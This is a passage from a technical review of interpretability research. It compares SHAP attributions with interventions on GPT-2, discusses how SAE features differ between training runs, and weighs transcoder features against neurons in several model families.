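These weak results aren't a fair test of SHAP as an explanation of GPT-2, because SHAP explained the probe while the interventions measured GPT-2's own output. Even scores that described the probe perfectly would predict the interventions' effects poorly if GPT-2 and the probe used different features.

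Averaging probably also explains why SHAP gave no information about the direction of an ablation's effect. For a linear probe, the scores follow the Linear SHAP formula, so a feature's positive and negative scores cancel to nearly zero when averaged over many reviews. The probe's weights don't have this problem. Even for individual reviews, the correlation between SHAP scores and the direction of the effect was only about 0.1.

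Xie and Al-Moubayed also edited sentences in ways that should change their sentiment. When they added a positive or negative clause to a neutral sentence, 79% of the time a feature whose activation had changed scored higher than one whose activation hadn't. When they deleted the only emotional word from a sentence, the figure was 52%, barely better than chance. An attribution for the shortened sentence is unlikely to highlight a feature when the word that activated it is gone.

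The attribution methods agreed with each other much more than with the interventions. For the probe with a hidden layer, the pairwise correlations among SHAP and two gradient-based methods ranged from 0.42 to 0.80. Agreement between methods that explain the same probe is therefore weak evidence that a feature matters to the language model.

### Features that change with the training run

A trained network's neurons are fixed, but training an SAE twice on the same network can produce different features. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) compares SAEs that differed only in their random starting weights. For an SAE with 131,000 features on an MLP in Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features appeared in both runs. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE's features are a useful way to divide up the activations, but not a complete list of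 the features the model really uses.

The features that don't reappear across runs may not matter much. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) found that stable features carry most of the information needed for reconstruction and prediction. Unstable features have little effect individually and mostly respond to rare, superficial patterns in the text. But groups of them can reflect a structure that does reappear, which each run divides into features differently.

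This is the same problem as with the rotated axes, since one run may produce a₁ and a₂ while another produces u and v. If we treat the two units as a single player, both runs give that player a score of 2. Scoring such groups would make attributions more stable but less detailed.

### Neurons inside the transcoders

Shabalin and Piotrowski found that many of a transcoder's features are close copies of single neurons. They call a feature a neuron feature if its input and output weights both point in nearly the same direction as those of one neuron. In 13 public transcoders for the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, these features accounted for a large share of all feature activations in late layers, often more than half, but were much rarer in early layers.

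The neuron features were also the most reproducible. In a transcoder with 32,000 features, 94% of them reappeared in a second training run, compared with about 9% of the other features. In Shabalin and Piotrowski's largest transcoder, with a million features, just over half of the features that reappeared weren't neuron features, although these other features were rarely active. Their claim that only neuron features reappear therefore goes slightly too far.

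A neuron feature typically activates about a third as often as its neuron, which may make the feature easier to interpret. A transcoder can therefore be useful even when it finds an existing neuron, because it separates the neuron's strongest responses from the weaker ones.

Ameisen and colleagues found that neurons did worse than transcoders both at reconstructing an MLP's output and at preserving the model's predictions. Shabalin and Piotrowski got the same result when they kept only the most active neurons. But after they trained a single linear correction for the MLP's output, neurons preserved the predictions better than transcoders did, while still reconstructing the output less accurately. Some of what transcoders reconstruct evidently has little influence on the model's predictions.

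Transcoder features did much better than neurons at recognising specific phrases. Shabalin and Piotrowski searched for the unit that best detected each of 1,500 two-word phrases, then checked whether the text that activated it most strongly contained the phrase. It did for 75.6% of the phrases with transcoder features, but for almost none with neurons. In a Gemma 4 model with many experts, and therefore many more neurons, the figure for neurons was 20.1%. The better choice of unit may depend on the layer, the model and how specific the explanation needs to be.

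Another option is to train the model so that its neurons are easier to interpret. The language models in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* have most of their weights fixed at zero, so each neuron has only a few connections. Their circuits often contain neurons that match natural concepts, but sparser weights also make the models less capable.
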